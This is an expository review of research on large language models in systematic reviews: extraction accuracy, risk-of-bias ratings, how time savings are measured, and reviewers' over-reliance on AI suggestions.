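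Some errors occur before the model interprets anything, because a PDF can scramble the rows and columns of a table. In *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-4 extracted 98.7% and 100% of items correctly when researchers gave them selected text from the articles instead of the PDFs. The test was also easier because someone had already found the relevant passages. In Helms Andersen and colleagues' test of Elicit and GPT-4o, every item that both tools got wrong involved tables, as did about two-thirds of the errors that only Elicit made. Most of the errors that only GPT-4o made involved ordinary text.

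Some values have to be calculated because an article implies them without stating them. In one example from Gartlehner's slides, a trial of the drug bimekizumab reported the number of patients in each group and the percentage who were male. Claude subtracted the men to get the number of women, and explained its method when asked. A team has to decide in advance whether it wants such calculations. If it does, a prompt that asks only for stated values will produce omissions. Otherwise, the person checking the data may mistake a correct calculation for an invented value.

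### Extraction with newer tools

Not all of the more recent results show an improvement. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, an August 2026 case study in health economics, found that AI-assisted extraction was accurate for an average of 72.9% of items per study (range 57.7% to 88.5%). About 13% of items were incorrect, 8% were missing and 5% were incomplete. Costs had the largest share of incorrect values, at 25.4%. The AI was least accurate on study characteristics, at 62.8%, and most accurate on patients' use of healthcare, at 84.2%. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, so background items still need checking even though they are usually easy.

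Tang and colleagues reported a far higher figure, 95.6%, but their test left out numerical outcomes. The two tests used different articles and items, so their results do not show how much better one tool is than the other.

A Canadian team plans a test that would be easier to compare with the six-review study. Its protocol, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, was posted in June 2026. The team will use 100 randomly chosen paediatric trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from February 2026. One person will extract data from each trial and another will check it. Separately, a third person will have Claude extract the same data and a fourth will check Claude's output. A blinded adjudicator will settle the differences.

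Each trial has 70 items, but some depend on others. If a team picks the wrong primary outcome, for example, the result it records for that outcome will also be wrong. The researchers will count such linked errors as one, which leaves 44 independent items per trial, or 4,400 in all. This partly addresses the clustering problem in the six-review study.

The team will also have Claude extract 25 of the trials again after a week and after a month, and will test whether it can find and correct its own errors, as an AI-only workflow would need to do. The adjudicator will not check items where both methods agree, so this study too will miss errors that the methods share. All the trials are open access, so they are more likely to have been in Claude's training data.

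### Judging bias in randomised trials

A model and human reviewers can agree on the facts of a trial but rate its risk of bias differently. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025, disagreed with Cochrane reviewers on 74 ratings. In 55 of these, the model had found the same facts as the reviewers but judged them differently. The other 19 disagreements were about the facts.

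Cochrane introduced its first risk-of-bias tool, RoB 1, in 2011 and a revised version, RoB 2, in 2019. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, compared four models' ratings with published human ratings, using 100 trials for each tool. They tested the models between March and May 2025. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 for RoB 1 but only from 0.06 to 0.13 for RoB 2.

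| | RoB 1 kappa | RoB 2 kappa | High-risk trials found with RoB 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 50% |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 55% |
| Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.27 | 0.13 | 5% |

With RoB 2, the models tended to flag problems where the human reviewers had found none. They also failed to find trial protocols online, even after correctly identifying the registration numbers. Reviewers need the protocol to check whether researchers reported only their more favourable results. But when Nyrhi and colleagues substituted the human rating for selective reporting wherever the protocol was missing, overall agreement hardly improved, so overly strict judgement seems to have been the bigger problem.

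Models can also be more lenient than human reviewers. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, gave GPT-4o the methods sections of 75 trials from Cochrane reviews that had used RoB 1. The human reviewers had rated 53 of the trials as high risk. GPT-4o also rated 28 of these as high risk, but it rated 12 as low risk. Its overall ratings matched the reviewers' for 50.7% of trials, compared with 37.1% expected by chance. Some of this leniency may be because GPT-4o was given only the methods sections, which normally do not say how many patients dropped out.

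Agreement was much higher, at 78.7%, when Rose and colleagues looked only at the randomisation process. Overall ratings are harder to match because a single area can decide them. In this test, a trial was low risk only if every area was low risk, and a high rating in any area made the whole trial high risk. If two raters agree on each of five areas 80% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all five only about a third of the time.

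Before LLMs, the best-known program for assessing risk of bias was RobotReviewer, which learned from human ratings. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* cites average agreement of 65% between RobotReviewer and people, compared with 79% between people. In later tests, such as *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (2019), reviewers could accept or change its suggestions.

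### Judging bias in observational studies

Observational studies need different risk-of-bias tools. In a study of acupuncture for nausea, for example, people who chose acupuncture may have been healthier or more hopeful than those who did not, and the reviewer has to judge whether the study accounted for such differences. This requires knowing what else affects nausea, which the article may not mention.

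Clark and colleagues' review of early tests found much higher error rates for observational studies than for randomised trials. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, cite two later tests with mixed results. In one, GPT-4 agreed with people on 61% of judgements using ROBINS-I, Cochrane's detailed tool for non-randomised studies. In the other, LLMs did well on cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, using the Newcastle–Ottawa Scale, a simpler checklist. The difference may come as much from the tools as from the studies. A model can often answer a checklist question from one sentence in the article, but ROBINS-I requires the reviewer to weigh several facts together.

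### When the experts also disagree

Gandhi and colleagues tested ChatGPT o3 in April and May 2025 on 50 randomised trials, each from a different published meta-analysis that had used RoB 2. Three of the researchers also rated every trial without seeing the original reviewers' ratings and settled their differences by discussion. This gave two sets of human ratings to compare with the model's.

| Overall rating | Original reviewers | New panel | ChatGPT o3 |
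|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 28 | 15 | 12 |
| Some concerns | 16 | 24 | 21 |
| High risk | 6 | 11 | 17 |

The panel agreed with the original reviewers on 54% of trials and with o3 on 46%. The original reviewers and o3 agreed on only 36%. Scoring o3 against the original reviewers' published ratings alone would have made it look very poor, but the panel's agreement with those ratings was also low.

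Of the 11 trials that the panel rated as high risk, o3 and the original reviewers each identified five, though not the same five. However, o3 also rated 12 trials as high risk that the panel did not, compared with one for the original reviewers. A team that left high-risk trials out of its meta-analysis would therefore lose far more data using o3's ratings than using the original reviewers' ratings.

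Other researchers have compared low AI scores with how often human reviewers disagree. Nyrhi and colleagues point out that trained reviewers typically reach a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.20 with RoB 2, not far above their models' 0.06 to 0.13. Rose and colleagues cite agreement between people of 16% to 81%, and GPT-4o's 50.7% is well inside that range. These comparisons show that unreliable human ratings may partly explain an AI's low score. The AI's judgements could still be worse than a person's, because two raters can each agree with a third equally often while one makes much worse mistakes.

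The level of disagreement between human reviewers also varies. Members of Gandhi and colleagues' panel agreed with each other on 70% of overall ratings before discussing them, much more often than the panel agreed with the original reviewers. People who work together probably develop shared rules about what counts as a serious problem. *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* notes that intensive, standardised training may make ratings with RoB 1 considerably more consistent. A team could write similar rules into its prompt, which might correct a model that is consistently too strict.

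When Rose and colleagues ran GPT-4o twice with the same prompt and text, its overall rating changed for about a quarter of the trials. Disagreement among people cannot explain this inconsistency, and better rules would not fix it. The o3-mini-high model was more stable, giving the same rating 89% of the time for individual areas, but it could also repeat the same misjudgement.

Checking the reasons for a rating is therefore more useful than counting how often the model and the reviewer agree. If they differ on whether a trial's group assignments were concealed, someone can settle the matter by reading the article. If they differ only on how serious a problem is, the team instead has to decide what standard to apply to all its trials.

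## How much time AI saves and how it is counted

Claims that AI saves more than 90% of the time on a review task usually come from comparing how long a model runs with how long people take to do the same work. Researchers who also timed the people using the AI or checking its output have mostly found savings of about 20% to 65%. Few of them counted the hours spent writing and testing prompts, and in a small review those hours can cancel out the saving.

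### Four quantities that people call savings

A figure for time saved can describe any of these:

- **Running time:** how long the model takes to process the records or articles.
- **Records not read:** the workload reduction, as a share of all records.
- **Hours on a task:** how long people spend on screening or extraction, with and without AI.
- **Hours to a finished product:** the hours on the task plus the time people spend setting up the AI, checking its output and correcting its mistakes.

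A team planning a review needs to know how many hours the finished review will take, but it is much easier to measure a tool's running time or the number of records people did not have to read. Studies also use terms inconsistently. *Artificial Intelligence Resources for the Screening of Titles and Abstracts*, a 2026 scoping review, found that some studies used "cost" for the money saved and others used it for the extra share of documents that people had to screen.

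A tool usually cuts the number of records to read by more than it cuts the hours, because the records it rejects tend to be the easy ones. In the earlier acupuncture example, the tool cut the records to read from 5,000 to 950, a workload reduction of 81%. If a person needs 20 seconds for each record the tool rejects and a minute for each one it keeps, reading everything would take about 38 hours and reading only the kept records about 16. The tool would then save 59% of the hours. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, a 2025 test of GPT-4o, reports simulated workload reductions of 65% to 85%, which may also be larger than the savings in hours.

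### Hours that nobody timed

Some published savings in hours are estimates. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025) tested the OLIVER screening program on two psychiatric reviews, one with 821 abstracts and one with 7,741. They assumed that a person needs 30 seconds per abstract, a figure from earlier research. Two people screening every abstract would need a combined total of about 14 hours for the smaller review and 129 for the larger one. They propose replacing one of the two people with OLIVER, which would cut the human time to about 7 and 64.5 hours.

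The 50% saving comes from replacing one of two people, so it would be the same however well OLIVER screened. The number of hours depends on the assumed 30 seconds per record. In the test of the ISLaR platform, people took 66 seconds per abstract, and at that speed the larger review would need 284 hours instead of 129. At the 19 seconds per record that clinicians averaged in another experiment, it would need 83 hours.

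The estimate also leaves out the time needed to settle disagreements. In the larger review, OLIVER found the most included studies (60 of 71) when it used the model grok-4-fast with criteria rewritten to favour inclusion, but this version also kept 1,548 abstracts that people had rejected. Rereading these at 30 seconds each would take about 13 hours, or a fifth of the 64.5 hours saved, though two human screeners would also have had some disagreements to settle. Godhwani and Benrimoh recommend a different version, in which one model reviews another's decisions. It found at most 39 of the 71 studies, so a team using it would save time partly by accepting a much weaker second screener.

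### Timed experiments by the tools' developers

In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) timed people using LEADS, a small model they made by training the general-purpose model Mistral 7B on data from thousands of systematic reviews.

In the screening experiment, 15 clinicians each worked on ten review topics, choosing up to ten studies from a list of 30 for each topic. For half of the topics, they also saw LEADS's ranking of the studies and its reasons. In the extraction experiment, two medical researchers each completed 360 short tasks from 90 trial articles, half of them with LEADS's answers in view.

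| | Without LEADS | With LEADS | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, time per topic | 580 seconds | 449 seconds | 22.6% |
| Screening, recall | 0.78 | 0.81 | |
| Extraction, time per task | 113.9 seconds | 83.3 seconds | 26.9% |
| Extraction, accuracy | 0.80 | 0.85 | |

The paper reports a 20.8% saving in screening time, which differs slightly from the saving calculated from its own averages. It also describes random assignment in one place but states in another that the experiments were not randomised. Participants knew when they had AI help and, at least for extraction, recorded their own times.

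The saving of 131 seconds per topic is about 4.4 seconds per record. If it held in a real search with 5,000 records, each screener would save about six hours. However, up to a third of the records in the experiment were relevant, far more than in most searches. The clinicians also knew roughly how many studies to choose, so they could choose most of them from the top of LEADS's ranking and skim the other records. In a real review, nobody knows in advance how many studies are relevant.

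An earlier system from the same group, TrialMind, appeared to save more time. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, built it on GPT-4 and tested it with two participants. Each participant looked for the ten most relevant records in each of four sets of 100. TrialMind had ranked the records in two of the sets. With the ranking, screening took 44.2% less time and recall was 71.4% higher in relative terms.

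Two people each extracted data from ten studies, correcting TrialMind's draft for five and starting from scratch for the other five. The drafts cut extraction time by 63.4% and raised accuracy by a relative 23.5%. These figures come from only ten extractions with AI help and ten without, so a few unusually long articles in one group could have changed them a great deal.

In both experiments, the developers chose the tasks and prepared the forms that participants used. Both papers also list a company, Keiji AI, among author affiliations or current addresses. The savings therefore need independent confirmation.

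A larger experiment on a related task found a similar range of time savings. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 clinical research coordinators extracted information from trial protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run. Each coordinator corrected an AI draft for one protocol and filled in an empty spreadsheet for another, and together they completed 97 tasks. The median time per protocol fell 40%, from 150 minutes to 90. The mean fell 28%, from about 168 minutes to 121. The mean is more useful for planning because a team's total hours equal the mean multiplied by the number of documents.

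### The randomised trial in Japan

Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, ran a randomised crossover trial, in which the same people work both with and without AI. Five experienced reviewers at a national infectious-disease centre each received four assignments to read an article about mpox and fill in a form. They had a summary written by OpenAI's o3 for nine of the 20 assignments and only the article for the other 11.

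The reviewers took an average of 27.5 minutes with the summary and 34.5 minutes without it. After adjustment for differences between reviewers and articles, the saving was 7.9 minutes (95% confidence interval −1.5 to 17.3). The true effect could therefore plausibly range from about 4% more time to half the time. An assessor who did not know which reviewers had used AI found no errors with either method.

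The trial was too small to settle whether the summaries save time. Ishikane and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of ten minutes, and the times varied more than they expected. A trial would need nearly 60 assignments to have an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 7.9 minutes, judging by the width of the confidence interval.

The study also used o3 to help with only one of the reviewers' tasks, summarising the article. They still had to download it, assess it, propose a clinical action and submit the form. The researchers had prepared the summaries beforehand, so the measured times exclude the model's running time and the work of setting it up.

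Challener and O'Horo (2026), two Mayo Clinic physicians, examined the trial's published data and code and found further problems, which they report in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*. One reviewer received the same article twice, 11 days apart, and took 58 minutes without AI and then 36 minutes with it. Having already read the article probably explains part of the difference. The AI summaries were also in Japanese, the reviewers' native language, while the articles were in English. Reviewers without AI could use translation software, but they still had more text to read.

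These problems probably made the AI look more useful than it was. However, the program gave o3 only the first 10,000 characters of each article, or 19% to 30% of the text, which may have made the AI look less useful. For the two articles that reported original research, this limit cut off some or all of the results.

The absence of errors is not very informative either. The summaries had no fields for treatment effects or group sizes, so the trial did not test the numbers that a meta-analysis needs. Challener and O'Horo also found mistakes in an entry that the assessor had marked as accurate. The reviewer had written that a study's enrolment period started in April instead of August, and described 309 people with mpox as 309 vaccinated people.

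### Adding the time spent on checking

Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, timed the AI's data extraction and the human check of its answers separately. They built a custom version of ChatGPT, using what the paper calls GPT version 3.5, and tested it on 20 studies from two health reviews. People took an average of 36 minutes to extract the data from a study. The custom GPT took 26.6 seconds, and a person then spent 13 minutes reviewing its answers.

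The custom GPT saved 99% of the time when only its running time was counted, and 63% when human review was included. The researchers also went through five versions of the prompt but did not report how long this took. If it took longer than the time the tool saved, about seven and a half hours across the 20 studies, the whole process was slower than extraction by hand.

ISLaR's developers claim that it reduces time by over 90%, but this figure leaves out checking because the platform ran without human help in their test. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* reports that ISLaR took 2.99 seconds per abstract, compared with 66.12 for a person, and 7.49 seconds per full article, compared with 80.86. If a person then checked each abstract at the usual speed, the team would save no time compared with one human screener and about half the time compared with two. The paper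 acknowledges that researchers still need to measure how long people take to correct the platform's mistakes.

The AI's running time can also leave out work that the AI creates. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, a 2026 review, GPT-4o took 3.5 seconds per article to screen titles and abstracts. It kept 52 reports after full-text screening, while people screening by hand kept 18, so someone had to rule out at least 34 that did not belong in the review.

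The time reported for AI can include some of the human work involved but not all of it. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, extracting data from 11 articles took 3.5 hours with GPT-4o, compared with 25 to 30 hours for people. The 3.5 hours included the time researchers spent pasting questions into the chatbot, but not the time needed to find and correct its wrong answers.

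The largest claimed time savings come from comparing a model's running time with human labour. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* reports a 19.3-fold gain in efficiency because gpt-oss-120b completed the work for one pathogen in 20 hours, compared with an estimated 385 hours of human labour. People could do something else during those 20 hours, so the ratio does not show how much labour a team would save. The model extracted data from an average of 395 articles per pathogen. If checking each one took 13 minutes, as in the custom GPT study, people would still have about 86 hours of work.

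### When the set-up pays for itself

The number of tasks needed to recover the set-up time is the set-up time divided by the time saved per task. Time spent on checking and correction must be subtracted from the time saved. With LEADS, people saved 30.6 seconds per extraction task. If a team spent ten hours (36,000 seconds) on set-up, it would make up that time after 36,000 / 30.6, or about 1,180 tasks.

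The LEADS experiment had four tasks per article, so this comes to about 294 articles. The reviews the developers used to build LEADS included about 21 studies each, so a team would break even after about 14 such reviews. The table uses the same ten hours of set-up for the other results.

| | Time saved | Work needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| LEADS, extraction | 30.6 seconds per task | 1,180 tasks (294 articles) |
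| LEADS, screening | 131 seconds per 30 records | 8,240 records |
| Japanese trial | 7.9 minutes per article | 76 articles |
| Custom GPT | 22.6 minutes per study | 27 studies |

A team that saved 41 minutes per study, as in Gartlehner and colleagues' six reviews, would break even after 15 studies. Those reviews used much longer extraction forms, so the AI could save more work. The Japanese result is also very uncertain. A team would break even after 35 articles at the upper end of the confidence interval, and never at the lower end.

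Ten hours of set-up is only an example. A team with a short form and a ready-made tool may need much less, while one that has to test several prompts against human answers may need more. It is also easier to recover the set-up time if the team can reuse the work. In the 2025 test of GPT-4o mentioned above, researchers developed their prompts on 1,045 records from a review that they keep up to date, then applied the prompts to another 11,939 records and two later updates.

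The prompts found every study in the final review, but their recall for records that people had kept at the abstract stage ranged from 58% to 100%. A team that reuses a prompt should therefore set aside time to retest it at each update.

A time saving on one task is also a smaller percentage of the time spent on the whole review. If extraction takes a fifth of a team's hours, a 27% saving on extraction reduces the total by about 5%, and even a 90% saving would reduce it by only 18%. A UK government comparison of a whole review done with and without AI found a time saving of 23%.

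### Whether better models save more

The LEADS, TrialMind, custom GPT and Japanese experiments all used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well save more time, although answering faster would make almost no difference. If the custom GPT had answered instantly, its time saving would have risen only from 62.7% to 63.9%, because nearly all of the remaining time was spent on people checking the output.

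Greater accuracy would help more, since people would have fewer mistakes to correct, but they would still have to check every answer to find them. To save 90% of the 36 minutes that people needed in the custom GPT study, a reviewer would have to check each study in under four minutes. For a long form, this probably means checking only some of the answers.

Recent tests do not yet support skipping the checks. *ReviewPilot* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents divide the work of screening and extraction. In results published in October 2026, 70% to 71% of its extracted answers fully matched the reference data and came with a passage that the software could locate in the article. With a simpler method using a single prompt, 53% to 56% of answers met both criteria. Some of the other answers may have been right but lacked a locatable passage. Someone still has to judge whether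 each passage supports the answer, although having the passage should make checking faster.

Better models still need careful set-up. *EviStreams* (Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 125 studies from four areas of medicine. Within each area, the models' F1 scores differed by less than 0.05, but the instructions for each item sometimes mattered far more. On one form about tests for oral cancer, Claude's score fell from 0.72 to 0.25 when the researchers removed the hints, rules and examples and left only a description of each item.

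This was an extreme case, and the median gain from the fuller instructions was only 0.014. The researchers had also refined the instructions on articles from the same reviews they used for testing, so the gain in a new review could differ. But a team cannot easily tell in advance which items will need detailed instructions, so it has to run a pilot. EviStreams suggests trying each form on three to five articles first.

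Kosuri and colleagues also examined 1,003 differences between the models' answers and the published data, mostly from articles where the models had scored poorly. Model errors accounted for 30% of the differences, while 68% came from problems such as mistakes in the published data, ambiguous definitions and flaws in the scoring. A team using a more accurate model would still have to resolve ambiguous definitions. In EviStreams, two people also check every value and a third settles their disagreements, so most of the human work remains whichever model the team chooses.

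## How trust in AI suggestions changes reviewers' decisions

People check the AI's work in almost every published AI-assisted review. Abogunrin, Liu and Zerbini (2026), in *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS*, found 111 health reviews up to September 2025 that reported using AI, and none of the tools worked fully on its own. But human checking protects a review only if people overrule the AI when it is wrong. In experiments they often don't, though most of those experiments took place outside evidence reviews.

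### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude, such as a reviewer's belief that the AI is usually right. Reliance is what the reviewer does, such as accepting a suggested exclusion after a glance at the title. A reviewer may rely on a tool they distrust when a deadline is near, or check every suggestion from a tool they trust because the protocol requires it.

Automation bias does harm when the AI's advice is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a screener rejects an acupuncture trial because the AI did, although the abstract meets every criterion. An omission error is failing to act because the AI gave no prompt, as when a checker overlooks a second nausea measurement that is missing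 from the AI's draft.

### When a second reader adds almost nothing

Suppose an AI and a person each miss 10% of relevant studies, and a study goes forward if either of them keeps it. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only 10% of that 10%, or 1% of relevant studies. Now suppose the person sees the AI's decisions and accepts 80% of its wrong exclusions. The review then misses 80% of that 10%, or 8% of relevant studies, which is only slightly better than the 10% the AI would have missed alone, even though the person has read every abstract.

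In general, the share of relevant studies lost is the AI's miss rate multiplied by the share of its wrong exclusions that the person accepts. A person checking this AI could accept no more than 30% of its wrong exclusions to match the roughly 3% of relevant studies that pairs of volunteers missed in the crowd trial.

The overall rate of agreement does not reveal this problem. In the earlier acupuncture example, the tool rejected 4,050 records, three of them relevant. A reviewer who accepted every rejection without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time but would miss all three relevant studies. Even a careful reviewer would find it hard to stay alert when only about one in 1,350 rejections is wrong.

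### Screening with the AI's opinion in view

The most direct evidence on abstract screening comes from preregistered experiments by researchers at Utrecht University. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making*, a January 2026 preprint, covers 977 people: Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees and Western professionals. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive AI recommendations, AI disapprovals or no AI input while they screened abstracts. Each person saw some abstracts with the name of a prestigious journal, some with a less prestigious one and some with no journal name.

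The AI's suggestions strongly and consistently influenced decisions in all three populations. Journal prestige had much less influence, and mainly led people to include irrelevant abstracts that carried a prestigious journal's name.

Mistaken AI disapprovals are a bigger risk for a review than mistaken approvals because they can lead reviewers to exclude relevant studies. The effect could be smaller or larger in a real review, where one person sees both kinds of opinion from the same tool over thousands of records and can judge how often it is right.

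Medical expertise reduces the influence of wrong advice but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers, who had simulated the product, made the first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

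| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are very large, but the 30% error rate was also high. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI. Correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely, and wrong advice lowered accuracy below the baseline. Whether such a tool helps overall therefore depends on both how often it is wrong and how people respond to its advice.

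In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, once alone and once with AI support. They did better overall with AI, but the rate of automation bias, in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, was 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the consequences worse. Experienced experts relied less on the AI. Those who felt more confident during the AI-assisted decisions relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that they checked the advice well.

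AI advice can also make people less willing to admit doubt. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who answered difficult questions and could always decline to respond. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to decline, whether they had asked for it or it appeared on the screen unrequested. People with access to the advice answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, and were almost twice as confident.

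These were not screening tasks, and because the advice was always wrong, the results do not measure the net effect of a useful tool. But screeners are supposed to keep any abstract they are unsure about, and extractors to write "not reported" when an article does not give a value. AI advice could weaken both safeguards if it makes people feel sure too easily.

Checking AI drafts can still work well enough. In the six-review comparison of data extraction, people who checked Claude's drafts made slightly fewer errors overall than people who worked without AI. But their data contained slightly more invented values, perhaps because they sometimes accepted ones Claude had made up.

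### Good suggestions or weak checking?

If reviewers accept nearly every suggestion, the tool may be very good or the reviewers may not be checking properly. A 2019 user study of RobotReviewer, a pre-LLM program for assessing risk of bias, shows how hard it is to tell which.

In *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, 41 volunteers, all but five of whom had completed at least one systematic review, each assessed four trial articles chosen at random from a set of 52. In two of the articles, RobotReviewer had already rated four areas of bias as "low" or "high/unclear" and highlighted supporting text. The volunteers could change both the ratings and the highlights. The other two articles started with no ratings or highlights.

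The volunteers kept 301 of the 328 suggested ratings (about 92%). They averaged 755 seconds per article with the suggestions and 824 seconds without, a saving of 8%. The paper's main result is a saving of 25% (relative time 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.92), based on a statistical model that adjusts for differences in people's speed and reduces the influence of a few very slow assessments.

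The researchers, who had developed RobotReviewer, argue that the volunteers did check its work. They reason that people who approved suggestions without much reading would have saved far more than 25% of their time, and the volunteers spent over 12 minutes on each article. The volunteers also edited or replaced the highlighted text for 38% of the suggestions.

The time is fairly good evidence, but the edits are weaker. A volunteer could tidy the highlights and still accept a wrong rating, and the rating is what affects the review. Volunteers changed only 8% of the ratings.

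In earlier research, RobotReviewer agreed with people 65% of the time on average, which gives another reason for doubt. If the volunteers had rated the articles without seeing its suggestions, they would probably have disagreed with far more than 8% of its ratings. If so, some of them must have changed their minds or never formed a view of their own.

That comparison is rough because the 65% comes from other articles. A highlighted passage can also give a reviewer a good reason to change their mind, and many risk-of-bias ratings are borderline. RobotReviewer's suggestions may have been unusually good because its training data and the test articles both came from Cochrane reviews.

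The researchers could not settle the question because they compared the suggestions only with the volunteers' final answers, which the suggestions may have influenced. A better test would have an independent panel rate the same articles, then count how often volunteers corrected RobotReviewer when the panel thought it was wrong. Some volunteers also worried that the suggestions could lead to weak checking. One liked the suggested text "so long as it doesn't make people lazy".

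### Who catches the AI's mistakes

The researchers acknowledge that the RobotReviewer volunteers were probably more open to new technology than most reviewers. That may matter, because people who like AI can be worse at checking its output. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found this outside medicine, in an experiment where 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports.

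Each participant saw ten tables, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and decided whether the value was correct. The researchers had prepared the values, including errors like those LLMs had made in earlier work. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value.

A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall. Attitude predicted performance better than demographic factors. But Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they usually work.

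The type of error also made a big difference. Participants caught:

- 82% of values with a spelling mistake, such as two confused digits
- about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions
- 31% of values that broke the definitions in the instructions.

In a medical review, taking a nausea score from day three instead of day five would be like the second type. Entering a standard error as a standard deviation would be more like the third. A checker may stop after finding the number in the article, and only someone who understands the difference between the two will notice the mistake.

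However, trust in the AI may explain little of the 31%. The definitions may have been too hard for people without training, and the experiment could not test this because it had no group that worked without AI values. In one table, the AI's value was right, but participants needed specialist knowledge to see why, and only 21% judged it correctly.

Beck and colleagues also tested whether extra effort discourages people from correcting the AI. Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they marked one as wrong. They marked fewer values as wrong than the other half did and left more errors uncorrected, but overall accuracy fell only slightly because they also rejected fewer correct values. People who check extracted data usually face the same extra work, since they have to find the right number in the article to replace a wrong one.

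### The cost of distrust

Sceptics in the emissions experiment also rejected more correct values. This did little harm because more than half of the scored values were wrong, but with an accurate tool, sceptics would have fewer errors to find and more correct values to spoil. For example, if 10 of the 100 items in an AI's draft are wrong, a trusting checker who fixes five of them and spoils one correct item leaves six errors, while a sceptic who fixes eight but spoils six correct items leaves eight.

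In screening, too much scepticism about the AI's exclusions only adds articles to read.

Repeated checking can also use up the time that AI saves. In the custom GPT study, the AI still saved about 23 minutes per article after one 13-minute check. A second check of the same length would reduce the saving to about 10 minutes, and a third would make the process slower than extraction by hand.

Teams may have good reasons to do this extra checking. Younan and colleagues concluded that people had to rescreen the excluded studies in both workflows with AI because recall was low. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of research findings that the librarian Tay maintains, lists a small qualitative study in which researchers did more checking because AI tools gave confident answers with unclear sources.

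But people can also distrust a tool more than its errors justify. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people turn against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms do better than people overall. A review team might drop a tool after it misses one well-known trial, even if the team's own screeners miss more trials. Distrust can extend to the finished report, as it did among readers of the AI-assisted report in the UK government comparison.

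### Remedies for over-reliance

Hiding the AI's answers from reviewers is the surest way to keep their decisions independent. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a software-engineering review, two people screened 385 records without seeing the model's labels or each other's decisions. They agreed to keep 115 records, and the model had kept all but one of these. This recall of 99.1% is more convincing because the model's labels could not have influenced the reviewers.

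The Utrecht experiments partly tested the remedy of hiding the AI's answers from reviewers, because one group made its decisions without AI input. They did not test whether a team finds more studies by hiding the answers and then resolving the disagreements. Hiding the answers also does not reduce the reading for records that a person screens, so it suits checking a sample, or a review in which the AI replaces one of two human screeners.

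**Deciding first** means committing to an answer before seeing the AI's. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* recommends using an LLM this way to double-check human decisions, especially for novices and small teams, but says the effect of its recommendations still needs to be measured. The pathology experts in Aubreville's experiment had judged independently before they saw the AI's advice, and some still abandoned correct judgements. The experiment had no group that saw the advice from the start, so it cannot show whether deciding first helped.

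A screening team could limit the harm from wrong AI suggestions by letting reviewers use them to restore records they had rejected, but never to reject records they had kept. Wrong suggestions could then add reading but could not cause reviewers to lose a study they had found.

Source passages make an AI's answer quicker to check. The *TiAb Review Plugin*, for example, shows the model's estimated probability of inclusion, its reasons and highlighted passages beside each abstract. A reviewer can easily see when a passage does not support the decision. But Macnamara (2026) warns that even highlighting may lead people to favour the marked information over the rest of the article. They could then miss a result that the AI also missed.

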